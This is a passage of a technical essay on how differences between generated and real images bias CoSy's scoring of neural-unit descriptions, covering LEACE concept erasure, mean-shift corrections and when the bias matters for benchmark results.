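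A larger problem arises when the concept is more common among the generated images than among the real ones. Let $\beta$ be the difference between these two shares. If the concept changes the mean features by a vector $\mathbf{c}$ and generation changes them by $\mathbf{o}$ for every image, the groups differ by

$$\delta = \mathbf{o} + \beta\,\mathbf{c}.$$

After the erasure this difference is zero, so $\mathbf{o}' = -\beta\,\mathbf{c}'$, where the primes mark the effects that remain. If the concept appears in 80% of the generated images and 20% of the real ones, $\beta$ is 0.6. Then either the concept no longer affects the mean features, or images with the same content still differ by origin, in the direction opposite to the concept's remaining effect. He and colleagues prove that this conflict arises for any two associated labels.

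In CoSy, $\beta$ is 1 because every concept image is generated and every control is real. Applying *LEACE* to those images alone would make the concept and control means equal, erasing any sign that the unit responds to the concept. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes a related method, SPLINCE, that also preserves the covariance between the features and a chosen label. This would protect the concept, but by the same equation, some difference between generated and real images would have to remain.

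He and colleagues propose a version of *LEACE* that equalizes the means separately for each value of the label one wants to keep. They tested it on attributes of faces and on chest X-rays, not on generated images. After ordinary *LEACE*, the attribute they wanted to hide could still be detected among images with the same task label in all four general-purpose encoders. On the X-rays, their version recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost on the intended task under ordinary *LEACE*, and it hid the attribute about as well within each group.

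For measuring units, their version would need real and generated images both with and without the concept. With all four groups, one can measure the unit's response to the concept directly from the photographs. Erasure is more useful for correcting many units at once, or for concepts without photographs. One would estimate $\delta$ from pairs of real and generated images with matched content and assume it also applies to the new concepts.

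If the experimenter knows each image's origin, the correction is even simpler. An appendix to *LEACE* shows that the smallest sufficient change is then to subtract the difference between the group means. For a single unit, the experimenter measures the average change in activation from real images to matched generated ones, then subtracts it from the unit's activations on generated images. Like generated controls, this corrects a constant shift but not one that depends on the concept.

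### Where the bias would matter little

Many uses of CoSy would still work despite a shift of 0.4 standard deviations. One example is comparing two methods' descriptions of the same unit to see which is better. Both MAD scores use the same controls, so the controls' mean cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. This leaves a comparison between two sets of generated images, which a constant shift does not affect.

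The best scores in the benchmark are also too high for a moderate shift to explain. In the next-to-last layer of two ImageNet ResNets, the description methods CLIP-Dissect and INVERT reached mean AUCs of 0.93 to 0.96 and mean MADs of 3.2 to 5.0. Subtracting 0.4 from those MADs would still leave a strong response. But in the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the two methods had mean MADs of only 1.3 and 1.7, so the same shift would account for a quarter to a third of those scores.

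A third method, MILAN, gives some indirect evidence that most of the tested units inside the networks do not respond much more strongly to generated images than to real ones. If they did, even poor descriptions should have scored an AUC clearly above 0.5. MILAN's descriptions were often vague, such as "white areas", and its mean AUC was 0.44 for one ResNet and 0.53 for ViT-B/16. Some units could still respond more strongly to generated images and others more weakly, because these shifts could cancel in the averages.

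Comparisons between layers are less reliable because each layer's score includes its own origin shift. In CLIP and DINOv3, traces of a generator's decoder are easier to detect in the middle layers than in the last layer. Kopf and colleagues found lower scores in the earlier layers of ResNet18 and concluded that the methods describe those units less accurately. They may well be right, since early units often detect patterns that are hard to put into words. Rescoring every layer with generated controls would show how much of the trend remains.
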